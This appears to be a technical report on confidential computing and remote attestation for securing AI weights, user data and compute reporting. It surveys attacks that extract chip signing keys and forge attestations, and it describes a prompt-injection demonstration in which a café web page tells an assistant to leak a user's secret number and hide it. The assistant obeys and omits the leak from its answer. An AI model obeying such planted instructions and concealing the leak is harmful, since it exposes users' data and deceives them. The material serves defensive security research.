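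Azure's virtual machines had no direct access to the chip's attestation. Microsoft puts its own software layer, called a paravisor, between the customer's operating system and the hardware. The paravisor requested a report from the chip when the machine started and stored it in a TPM emulated in software. Customers who later asked for evidence got the stored report. They couldn't add a nonce to it, so it might describe the machine as it was weeks earlier.

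Azure's container service let some of the customer's programs request evidence directly. The customer could write a policy listing the programs allowed to run, and the chip's report included a digest of that policy. Software inside the virtual machine was responsible for enforcing the policy, but Microsoft hadn't published that software's source code, so the customer could confirm which policy the machine had received but not whether the software enforced it.

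Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that using these services is, strictly speaking, superfluous, which seems too strong. On an ordinary cloud server, an Azure employee with administrator rights or an intruder in the hypervisor could read a customer's memory. Here they would need altered firmware, and its digest wouldn't match Microsoft's published value. The conclusion is fair if the threat is Microsoft itself, which writes the firmware and publishes the value. The review found no evidence that any provider had abused this position.

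Some customers need protection from the provider itself, not only from its employees. The German certification body gematik requires confidential computing for uses that include electronic patient records. Its rules call for "provider exclusion", which means the infrastructure provider must be technically unable to access the cryptographic keys or build profiles of users. Based on the review's evidence, it seems unlikely that any of the five services could have met that requirement on its own.

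### Microsoft Azure Attestation

Azure customers can have Microsoft's own verifier, Microsoft Azure Attestation, check their machines. The customer writes a policy and requests a check. The service then fetches the stored report from the virtual machine, compares it with the policy and signs a result, which Microsoft calls an attestation token.

The verification service runs in an Intel SGX enclave and provides evidence about itself, but only Microsoft can say what the service's digest should be. The evidence can therefore reveal that an intruder changed the service, but not that Microsoft released a version designed to give false results.

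Freshness is a separate weakness. A customer can include a nonce in its request, and the service returns it in the signed token, which shows that the service answered recently. But the underlying chip report dates from startup and doesn't contain the customer's nonce.

Eisoldt and colleagues describe Microsoft's verifier as optional for customers. An independent verifier would avoid the closed enclave, but it would receive the same stored report about a machine running the same closed firmware and paravisor. Later measurements would come from the imitation TPM, which signs with a key that Microsoft certifies. The reviewers checked that certificate against a key in an Azure FAQ, but they couldn't find out how the signing key had been generated.

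### Changes since the review

The review describes the services as they were in early 2025, and providers have since extended confidential computing to GPUs. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google announced confidential machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs in May 2025. The reviewers left out Azure's Intel TDX machines because they were only in preview. Kostal and colleagues study those machines in their 2026 draft on checking a processor and GPU together.

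Confidential GPUs add important protection for AI, since a protected processor is of limited use if the weights then go to an unprotected GPU. But the virtual machine that controls the GPU still includes the provider's firmware.

Open firmware would address the problem more directly. At the time of the review, Microsoft was developing an open-source version of its paravisor, OpenHCL, but hadn't yet put it into its confidential virtual machines. Besides the published code, customers need to be able to build it and get the same digest that their own machines report, and they need fresh evidence from the chip instead of a copy from startup. The corresponding tests for Amazon and Google are whether Amazon's evidence now covers the operating system and whether customers can reproduce the digest of Google's firmware.

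Cloud providers still supply some closed components. Cohere says that its encrypted service, which went on sale in September 2026, runs on low-level firmware and virtual devices that are partly closed source, and that the cloud platform supplies some of the closed parts.

### Flaws that a hostile host can use

Even with open firmware, the hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs, controls its connections to disks and networks, and can observe how long operations take. Asad and colleagues list timing and other side channels among the attacks that SEV-SNP doesn't claim to stop. On older AMD chips, the hypervisor could also read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and infer information from patterns in the ciphertext. Current chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding that, when switched on, prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext.

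Bugs have let hypervisors reach more than that. Shen and Qin list published attacks in which malicious host software corrupted a confidential virtual machine, took over its control flow or weakened its memory protection. In a 2025 attack, the host put its own code into the customer's operating system through startup data that the launch measurement didn't cover, so even perfect evidence about the firmware wouldn't have revealed it.

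Attestation helps operators recover from ordinary bugs, since a key broker can withhold keys from any machine that hasn't installed the fix. But this works only while the chip's signing keys remain secret, because anyone who stole them could forge the version number in the attestation.

### Physical attacks in 2025

Three research projects published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to get past its memory encryption. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

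Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built a device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and used it to extract an SGX attestation key.

A second team, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, built a device for less than 50 euros and used it to reach protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers, in an attack they called Battering RAM. The fixes Intel and AMD had released for the team's earlier attack didn't stop this one. KU Leuven says an attacker with limited access to the motherboard could carry it out without leaving a trace, and names data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes.

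WireTap and Battering RAM both worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, which current servers use. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the resulting attack, called TEE.fail. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000, and the paper describes it as within reach of a hobbyist. The attacker also needs control of the server's system software, which a cloud provider already has.

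The table includes a fourth attack, from 2026, that needs no physical access.

| Attack | Hardware affected | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard, a device costing under €50 | Access to protected memory |
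| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical access, control of the system software, under $1,000 of equipment | Intel certification key; signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Control of the server's software and stored firmware | The root seed behind the chip's signing keys |

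On Intel, TEE.fail extracted the key that vouches for a processor's attestation keys, from a machine that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. On AMD, it extracted keys that belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine. That breaks the virtual machine's confidentiality, even with ciphertext hiding, but it isn't the same as stealing the key the chip uses to sign its reports.

### What a stolen key is worth

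An attacker who reads one server's memory gets that server's secrets, but one who extracts a certified signing key can produce validly signed evidence for machines that have no protection at all. Chuang and colleagues used a key they had extracted to sign reports that didn't come from any Intel enclave.

They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check without stealing anything from NVIDIA. They presented genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer as their own, while their workload ran with no protection. The processor's evidence is supposed to show which GPU a virtual machine is using, but it can't be relied on for that once an attacker can forge it.

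A cloud provider that extracted a key from any of its own servers could pass off an ordinary machine as an approved one, get the decryption key from the broker and open the encrypted file of weights it already stores. It would be about as dangerous to the developer's weights as a provider that ran the verifier.

The theft needn't take place in the data centre, either. A relying party that accepts any genuine Intel processor would also accept evidence signed with a key from a second-hand server kept elsewhere. The server's owner would still need a copy of the encrypted file to steal the weights, and would have to redirect the hospital's connection to their own machine to steal the hospital's records.

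Azure's verifier has a similar exposure. Its defence against tampering is evidence from an SGX enclave running on servers in Microsoft's possession. There is no sign that Microsoft has extracted a key from them, but a customer worried about Microsoft can't treat the enclave's evidence as fully independent.

How much this matters depends on who has the machines. A large cloud provider could lose many customers if it were caught tampering, and its data centres have guards, cameras and access logs. When a hospital runs a developer's secret model on its own servers, the developer has to protect the weights from the hospital itself. The problem is worse still for compute reporting, because a developer that hides a training run from a regulator may own thousands of chips, employ people who know how they work, and have as much time alone with them as it likes. Baker and colleagues assume in their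 proposal for workload certificates that tampering would leave traces. An attack of the kind KU Leuven describes would violate that assumption, unless cameras or seals showed that someone had opened the server.

### An attack without physical access

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root seed from which the chip computes its signing keys. In 2021, other researchers had reached similar secrets on several generations of AMD chips by interfering with the chip's power supply, which required opening the server. Shen and Qin's attack can be carried out remotely by an attacker who fully controls the host's software and can replace its stored firmware. A cloud provider can do both, and an intruder who had broken deeply enough into its systems might be able to as well.

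The attack has two parts. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorised code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The second, BadFuse, uses that access to recover the seed.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first part a legacy attack and says it is impossible on firmware released since the 2021 fix. Shen and Qin reported the second part in April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that an internal expert saw no need for action, because an attacker would first have to exploit the flaw AMD had already disclosed.

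AMD's reply doesn't address the main danger. The host chooses which firmware to install, and it can go back to an old version long enough to extract the seed. AMD's versioned keys are meant to limit the damage from such a break-in, but whoever has the seed can compute the key for the latest version and sign a report falsely showing that the machine is fully patched. AMD's fix protects a server that stays on new firmware, but a customer can't reliably tell from the report whether the server did.

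Shen and Qin tested one model of Milan processor on one motherboard, and they claim the result only for that generation. Later chips may protect the seed properly. Shen and Qin mostly suggest changing the hardware or the code permanently built into the chip, which would not help Milan processors already in use.

### The makers' replies and recovery

Intel and AMD both say their products don't protect against physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research doesn't change the company's earlier position on such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

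AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP had already listed these attacks as out of scope, and Asad and colleagues argue that the new results confirm AMD was right to exclude them. But many people who use the technology have assumed otherwise. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain services that let anyone, anywhere, join with a machine that passed attestation, so that nobody would have to trust the operators. They advise, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." A customer who follows this advice can no longer claim that the provider doesn't need to be trusted.

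A technical fix isn't close. The memory encryption in server chips is weaker in some respects than the kind Intel once used in its SGX processors for personal computers. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel accepted this when it increased the memory the encryption could cover from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and report that Intel can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel has discontinued the older, stronger design, partly because it was slow. The paper considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. AMD's current firmware tests for a related kind of memory manipulation at startup and reports the result in the attestation, but Battering RAM gets round such a test because it begins only after the machine has started.

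What a customer can do after a theft depends on which secret has leaked:

- If the thief has only an AMD chip's key for one firmware version, an update gives the chip a new key, and verifiers can refuse the old version.
- If the thief has a chip's root seed, updates don't help. Verifiers have to stop accepting that chip altogether.
- If nobody knows that a theft has happened, the key stays valid, because the maker has no reason to revoke it.

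The last case seems the most likely, and it affects even equipment that a customer has kept locked up since it arrived. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's community forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key months or years before a processor is installed, for instance from one sold second-hand. Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take, and whether physically sealing an audited machine would help, but got no replies. Intel may well have a procedure, but buyers of used servers would benefit from a public answer.

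Relying parties can reduce the risk by restricting which machines they accept. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches that several blockchain services were adopting: checking that a machine is in a reputable data centre, and accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse specific machines, in addition to the chip maker's certificate. A list would exclude a second-hand server in a garage, but not a cloud provider that had extracted a key from a listed processor, so the customer would still be trusting the provider as physical host.

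For a developer to check a report against a list, the report must also identify the chip. Eisoldt and colleagues found that AWS machines signed their reports with the VLEK, which doesn't identify the chip.

### Cohere's Model Vault

On 16 September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added an encrypted option to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own deployment of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere promises customers that neither it nor the cloud provider can read their data, even while the model is processing it. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor, with an NVIDIA GPU in its protected mode.

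The customer runs a proxy, a small program from Cohere that encrypts each request so that only the protected machine can decrypt it. Before sending anything, the proxy checks the machine's attestation. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes different procedures for AMD and Intel processors. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself, on the customer's premises, but relies on NVIDIA's remote service to check the GPU's evidence. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks.

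This design avoids several of the problems described in the 2025 review. The cloud provider doesn't act as verifier. The evidence is recent and covers the kernel and serving software as well as the firmware. Cohere also publishes signed lists of approved measurements, with each release recorded in a public log. A customer who requires AMD hardware depends on fewer outside verifiers than one using Intel.

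| Party or component | Does Cohere ask customers to trust it? |
|---|---|
| Cohere's staff and systems | No |
| Cohere's code inside the protected machine | Yes, though customers can inspect and rebuild it |
| AMD or Intel, and NVIDIA | Yes |
| Intel Trust Authority | Yes, on Intel machines |
| Cloud provider as operator | No |
| Closed firmware and virtual devices from the cloud platform | Yes |
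| Whoever has physical access to the server | In effect, yes |

The rows about the cloud provider are hard to reconcile. Cohere lists the provider as untrusted, but says that closed components are trusted "as part of the hardware vendor's root of trust", even though some of them come from the cloud platform. Cohere admits that outsiders can't audit these components, and that how much a customer has to take on trust varies between platforms.

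Cohere also understates the physical risk, given the 2025 research. Its examples are attacks that need "deep physical access", such as probing inside the chip or analysing its power use. They leave out the much more ordinary threat of a 50-euro circuit board placed next to the memory.

Cohere's documentation says the code inside the protected machine is open source, and that anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. Customers should check this before relying on it, because Kerner reported on launch day that Cohere still planned to open-source the full serving software so that auditors could confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Cohere may have published the rest since. A customer can find out by building the software and comparing the digests. It would be sensible to examine the proxy the same way, since Cohere also supplies it and a faulty proxy could accept a bad machine.

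Intel lets customers check its verifier, Intel Trust Authority, by submitting a token and getting SGX evidence that every part of the service that handled it was running unmodified code. Cohere says this protects customers even from a rogue operator of the service. It could protect them from a rogue employee but, as with Microsoft's verifier, not from Intel itself.

### Court orders and neutral hosts

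A government may be able to force a provider to hand over data. Eisoldt and colleagues suggest that legal obligations such as the US CLOUD Act may be one reason providers have kept control of parts of their confidential services. They offer no evidence that any provider closed its firmware for this reason. Another explanation they give is that many customers lack the resources to supply and maintain their own firmware.

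Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says the company couldn't hand over a customer's prompts if ordered to. The keys never leave the protected machine and the service keeps nothing after it responds, so Cohere has no readable text to produce. If the protection holds, this reasoning is sound for a demand for past conversations. Cohere could still hand over what it can see from outside, including which model the customer used, when, and how much data passed back and forth.

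An order about future conversations would be harder to resist. A court might tell Cohere to release a version of the software that keeps copies. That would change the software's measurements, and Cohere would have to publicly approve the new ones or the proxies would not connect. An order to the cloud provider could be carried out without Cohere knowing, because the provider has the server and could attach a device to it or let government technicians do so. The hospital would then be relying on the courts in the provider's country and on the provider's willingness to challenge the order.

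Some customers can accept a cloud provider that could gain access to their workloads, because they worry more about each other. Eisoldt and colleagues make this point only about organisations that compute on shared data, such as banks looking for money laundering, but it may well apply to a developer and a hospital too. If both regard the provider as neutral, they can tolerate its closed firmware and its possession of the servers, and attestation still protects each of them from the other. A developer has less reason to regard its cloud provider as neutral if the provider also sells competing models.

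## Dividing trust and exposing misuse

A hospital that can't treat its cloud provider as neutral needs some other protection. One kind stops any party from acting alone, for instance by requiring two companies to approve each release of a model's key. Another kind lets a party act alone but makes the action visible to others.

Exposing misuse helps only after it has happened, so custody of weights depends mostly on prevention. But the risk of exposure may be enough to deter a company from changing a model or falsely reporting its compute use.

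A company that both issues and checks credentials could misuse them undetected, because it can create a credential that passes, it decides whether the credential passes, and nobody else has evidence to contradict it. Making the company's actions visible to others gives them that evidence. Preventing the misuse requires taking away the company's power to create the credential or to be its sole judge.

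### Reproducible builds

With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file and therefore the same digest. If a developer published harmless code but ran something else, anyone who rebuilt the published code would get a digest that didn't match the machine's.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how a single engineer could have exploited the system that Meta uses to run AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. Meta's staff compiled the virtual machine's firmware by hand. The firmware is supposed to check a 32-byte digest of each startup file, but the engineer could have swapped in a version that checks only the first four bytes. By including that version in a legitimate update, the engineer could have gotten Meta to approve and publish the new measurement.

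Four bytes can hold only about 4.3 billion different values, so the engineer can keep generating malicious startup files until one matches. Users' phones would then accept a machine the engineer controls. The altered firmware behaves normally in tests, and Trail of Bits thought even Meta's security engineers would be very unlikely to notice it.

Meta has since automated its builds and records which source code each one came from. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that it is still difficult to make builds that outsiders can fully reproduce. A reproducible build only removes the need to trust whoever compiled the code. Somebody still has to read the code, and the chip still has to report the digest accurately.

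### How a transparency log exposes equivocation

A transparency log is a public record whose keeper can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The keeper usually calculates a digest of each entry, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs until one is left. It signs that last digest, which covers every entry. The keeper can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by supplying only about 20 digests. A similar proof shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added.

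In the earlier example, the developer gives 999 customers a manifest with digest A and gives the hospital one with digest B. If the hospital's software accepts only manifests that are in the public log, the developer has to publish digest B there. The log then contains two entries with the same version number, so the hospital doesn't have to persuade other customers to compare manifests.

The log keeper could get around this by keeping two logs, one for the hospital and one for everyone else, each of which would pass its own checks. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, call this a split view and note that detecting it requires someone other than the keeper. Readers can compare what the keeper has shown them, or rely on independent witnesses. A witness keeps a record of the last version of the log it signed, and signs a new version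 only if the keeper proves that it extends the old one.

Suppose there are five witnesses and the hospital requires signatures from three. To maintain two conflicting logs, the keeper needs three signatures on each. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If the hospital required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest, but the hospital would stop accepting updates whenever two witnesses were offline.

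A log does not help against forged attestations, because a forger with a copy of a chip's key would report one of the approved digests from the log. A log also works only if people read its entries and can find out what they mean.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In the original design, Apple makes the chips, runs the servers, writes the software and publishes the log. The user's device checks the attestation, but Apple makes the device too. This arrangement is close to the one in the earlier table where one party holds every role.

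Apple relies heavily on visibility to make up for this. It promises that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison 2024). It also publishes the software for inspection, within 90 days of the log entry or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner, according to Apple's announcement on ComputerBase.

If Apple wanted to run altered software for one user, it would have to put that software's digest in the log, where researchers could see it, leaving permanent evidence signed by Apple. But researchers may have only the digest for up to 90 days, so the altered version could handle a lot of private data before they could inspect it. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple released source code for only some components, so researchers have to inspect the rest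 as compiled programs, which is harder.

Private Cloud Compute's public log can't show whether Apple has certified a key that isn't in one of its real servers, so users depend on Apple's internal controls. Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute, and Apple (2026) published the firm's report, which covers the year to April 2026. An auditor can examine processes that leave no trace in a public log, but users then have to trust the auditor.

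In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google Cloud, on machines with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation leads back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A chip maker that had kept copies of its own keys therefore couldn't forge the complete evidence by itself. This makes it harder for one company to create a credential that passes, which the log did not do.

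Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Like other lists of approved machines, it can exclude unlisted servers whose owners have extracted genuine keys through physical attacks, but it can't exclude a listed server that someone has tampered with.

Apple still approves all the software, and its devices won't trust any other, so the arrangement divides control of only the hardware. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers will continue to run alongside Google's.

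### An outside log keeper

For Private Processing, Meta gives the log to another company, Cloudflare, which signs each approved piece of software. WhatsApp contains Cloudflare's public key and rejects any software that Cloudflare hasn't signed.

| | Private Cloud Compute on Apple's servers | Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the chips | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | AMD and NVIDIA |
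| Who runs the servers | Apple | Google | Meta |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple | Meta |
| Who keeps the public record | Apple | Apple | Cloudflare |

Meta can't rewrite this record alone, but it could with Cloudflare's help. Cloudflare signs each period's entry without linking it to the one before. Trail of Bits points out that Cloudflare could therefore show one researcher a digest for a period and later show another researcher a different one. The two would have to compare their digests for every period to find the mismatch.

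Trail of Bits suggested including the previous digest in each new one:

new log digest = Hash(previous log digest, new entry).

Two researchers with the same latest digest would then know they had the same history. Meta replied that an attack already requires two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would rely less on any one third party. The October 2026 edition of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) still describes a simple log instead of the tree structure above. Cloudflare has little obvious reason to help Meta deceive WhatsApp's users, so the arrangement improves on a log that Meta kept itself, though independent witnesses would make it stronger.

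Meta also makes it harder to target a particular user. WhatsApp sends requests through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's network address from Meta. Meta would therefore have to risk serving altered software to many people to reach one target.

The review found mistakes that would have undermined the log even if it was run honestly. WhatsApp didn't check which of Meta's logs a proof came from, so an engineer could have registered malicious software in a test log that nobody watched. And if the check on a model or its standing instructions failed, the service started anyway without telling the user. Meta fixed both mistakes. Before launch, it had fully fixed 16 of the review's 28 findings and partly fixed four. The eight it left were of low or informational severity.

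Researchers can inspect Meta's programs but not its models or standing instructions, for which the log contains only digests. An outsider can therefore tell that Meta has changed a model, but not what the change does.

### Recording what leaves the machine

Software logs record which programs a company approved, but not what a program did with a particular user's data. An approved assistant used by a hospital might put part of a patient's record into a web search or pass it to the provider's safety team, and the hospital would have no way of knowing.

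Shiina and colleagues propose that user data should stay inside the TEE unless the service first records exactly what it is about to send, to whom and why. Their system, CORDE, does this in five steps:

1. The model asks to use an outside service, such as a search engine.
2. The program running the model sends the full request to a ledger in a separate TEE.
3. The ledger stores the request, gives it the next number in that user's sequence, and confirms.
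4. The program then sends the request to the outside service.
5. When the user later asks for the records, the ledger signs the user's nonce together with the latest number, n. The user checks that every record from 1 to n is there.

The numbering prevents the provider from leaving out an embarrassing record. The provider might still run two ledgers with the same approved software, write to one and show the user the other. To prevent this, each ledger generates its own key pair, and the program accepts only one ledger's public key. The user confirms which key that is before sending any data, and later checks that the same ledger signed the records.

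In a demonstration, a user gave the assistant a secret reference number and later asked about a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address and not mention it. The assistant sent the number, and its answer gave only the opening hours. CORDE didn't stop the leak, but the user could find the number in the recorded request.

The researchers tested CORDE on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that AI agents operate. They ran an open model, Qwen3-32B, on an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An average task took 154.34 seconds with the ledger and 153.66 without it, a difference of 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated apps matched a record. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the program held back the corresponding requests.

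The delay looks small partly because the tasks were long. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, which would add roughly 2% to a two-second answer that needed one search. The tests are good evidence that the system works when the provider runs it honestly, but they don't prove that it would stop a dishonest provider. The ledger and the model's program both ran on AMD processors, so someone who could forge AMD's evidence could imitate either.

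CORDE gives users evidence that the provider would otherwise keep to itself, but the evidence helps only if users read it. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid anything that leaves a visible trace. A provider willing to leave a trace could record an encrypted message that only it could read, and hope that nobody asked about it.

A similar ledger could help a developer that uses an outside custodian. If the key broker's measured software had to record each release in a third party's ledger before sending the key, the custodian couldn't leave out the entry. Shiina and colleagues didn't test this use.

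### Requiring several verifiers to agree

A key broker can prevent some bad releases by asking several verifiers. Suppose it asks three and releases the key if at least two approve the machine. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad machine, and their failures are independent. The chance that exactly two fail is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%.

The chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so the total chance of a wrongful release is 0.725%. With one verifier it would be 5%.

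But the verifiers may all rely on the same chip maker's root key. Suppose that root has a 2% chance of failing, and that all three verifiers approve the bad machine if it does. The chance of a wrongful release becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 2.7%.

Nearly three-quarters of that risk comes from the root, so even perfect verifiers would reduce the total only to 2%. If an attacker had to defeat two independent roots, each with a 2% chance of failing, the total would fall to about 0.76%. Apple's use of two roots on Google Cloud has this advantage.

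Stricter rules also raise the chance that an honest machine won't get its key. The table assumes that each verifier is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful release, independent verifiers | Wrongful release, one shared root | Chance that too few verifiers are online |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 6.9% | 1% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
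| Two of three | 0.725% | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Requiring approval from two of three verifiers is safer and more reliable than relying on one, though the broker has to pay for the extra checks. Requiring all three barely reduces the risk when the verifiers share a root, and it makes the service unavailable about 100 times as often as requiring two. It also lets any one verifier block the hospital's model.

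Customers have some choice of verifiers. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, now provides attestation for Google's confidential machines as an alternative to Google's own checks. If DigiCert and Google both voted on each machine, Google could no longer judge its own machines alone. The customer would still have to trust the chip maker, and the broker to count the votes honestly.

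### Splitting the key

Splitting the decryption key among several custodians removes the need for a single trusted broker. In secret sharing, each custodian gets a number called a share. Any group of at least a chosen size can combine its shares to rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose, for example, that the key is 7 and all arithmetic wraps round at 11, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line 7 + 5x. The three custodians get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 6 and 0. Together, the first two custodians can see that the line rises by 5 at each step, so its value at zero is 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps round to 7. A custodian who knows only that the line's value is 1 at x = 1 can't rule out any key from 0 to 10, because some slope fits each of them. Real schemes work the same way with much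 larger numbers.

For the hospital's model, each custodian would run its own broker and check the serving machine independently. It would then encrypt its share of the key with the machine's temporary public key, and the machine would combine two shares inside its TEE. If one custodian wrote and approved a program that leaked the weights, the other two could refuse to send their shares. That custodian could still create and accept a false credential, but it would no longer obtain the key by doing so.

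Splitting the key works only if the custodians decide independently whether to release their shares. If all three rely on NVIDIA's verdict about a GPU, a false verdict would lead them all to release their shares. Splitting the key also can't protect the weights once the machine has reassembled it, so the approved program and the hardware still have to be trustworthy.

Losing two of the three shares would make the encrypted file unreadable. A developer that still had the original weights could encrypt them again with a new key, but the hospital would have to wait. Similarly, if enough of the machines running CORDE's ledger fail, users can't retrieve their old records and may not be able to tell whether the failure was an accident or a cover-up.

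### Re-running samples in a neutral data centre

Adding verifiers wouldn't help much when two states distrust each other's chips, because every verifier would depend on evidence from those chips. The states could instead repeat some of the declared work on other hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both states physically secure.

During training, the developer would regularly save a snapshot of the weights and give the inspectors its digest. Afterwards, the inspectors would randomly choose some of the intervals between snapshots. For each one, the neutral cluster would load the first snapshot, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and check whether it reached the next snapshot. The developer couldn't change the snapshots to correct a false interval after it was chosen, because the inspectors would already have their digests.

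If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the intervals were false, 60 samples would catch the developer about 95% of the time. If only 1% were false, 60 samples would catch it 45% of the time, and the inspectors would need about 300 to reach 95%.

The 17-day run from the earlier example used 10,000 chips. If the developer had divided it into 1,000 intervals, a neutral cluster of 500 similar chips would need about 20 days to re-run 60 of them.

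The re-run gives both states a source of evidence about a training run other than the chips they distrust. But like a workload certificate, it covers only declared work. AI chips can also produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

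The neutral cluster also needs the code, data and weights in usable form, so both states have to trust its chips and guards. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and a state could reasonably hesitate to send its best model there.

They find another method, limiting the connections between groups of chips, especially promising. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send out a model's answers but too slow for the constant exchanges of a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. As long as nobody changed the cables, this would make some secret training impractical rather than just expose it.

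### Guarantee processors with joint control

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the UK research agency ARIA, proposes a design called flexHEG. It seals every AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a trusted second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about the AI chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the signing key and can permanently disable the AI chip.

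The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that it accept new rules only if enough members of a named group approve them. That group could be the chip's owner alone or several states. With joint control, no state could secretly loosen the rules for its own chips or tighten them for a rival's.

The design would take away much of the AI chip maker's power to create a false record, because a separate processor signs the record, and every state can examine that processor's open-source design. The states would still have to check that factories built that design and didn't keep copies of the keys. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the supply chain secured and monitored to every party's satisfaction.

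The enclosure can be simpler if the states only want to check past work. It then only needs to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could secretly open a large number of devices. A promise about future work is harder to secure, because a state might openly break the enclosures and carry on. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before the state could bypass the rules.

Joint control also creates a new way for the system to fail. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they install an update regularly, perhaps every three months. If updates needed approval from several states, one state's refusal during a diplomatic quarrel could delay an urgent security fix or shut down every chip in the scheme. The states could agree in advance that security fixes need fewer approvals than new rules, although they would then have to agree on what counts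 as a security fix.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. They estimate that building it into new chips would take one to four years, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. A quicker option is to put a guarantee processor in a replacement for the network card that connects an AI chip to other chips. Scher and Thiergart think one version of this card could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips.

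### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed a declared procedure without revealing the private data involved or relying on a trusted chip. As long as the cryptography holds and the proof system has no mistakes, even a company that made the chip, ran the server and wrote the software couldn't practically create a false proof that passed. Customers can check the proof themselves.

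The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from switching weights later. The provider then proves that each answer follows from the committed weights and the customer's request. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the provider prove a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, each with a random challenge that a cheating provider would almost certainly fail. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

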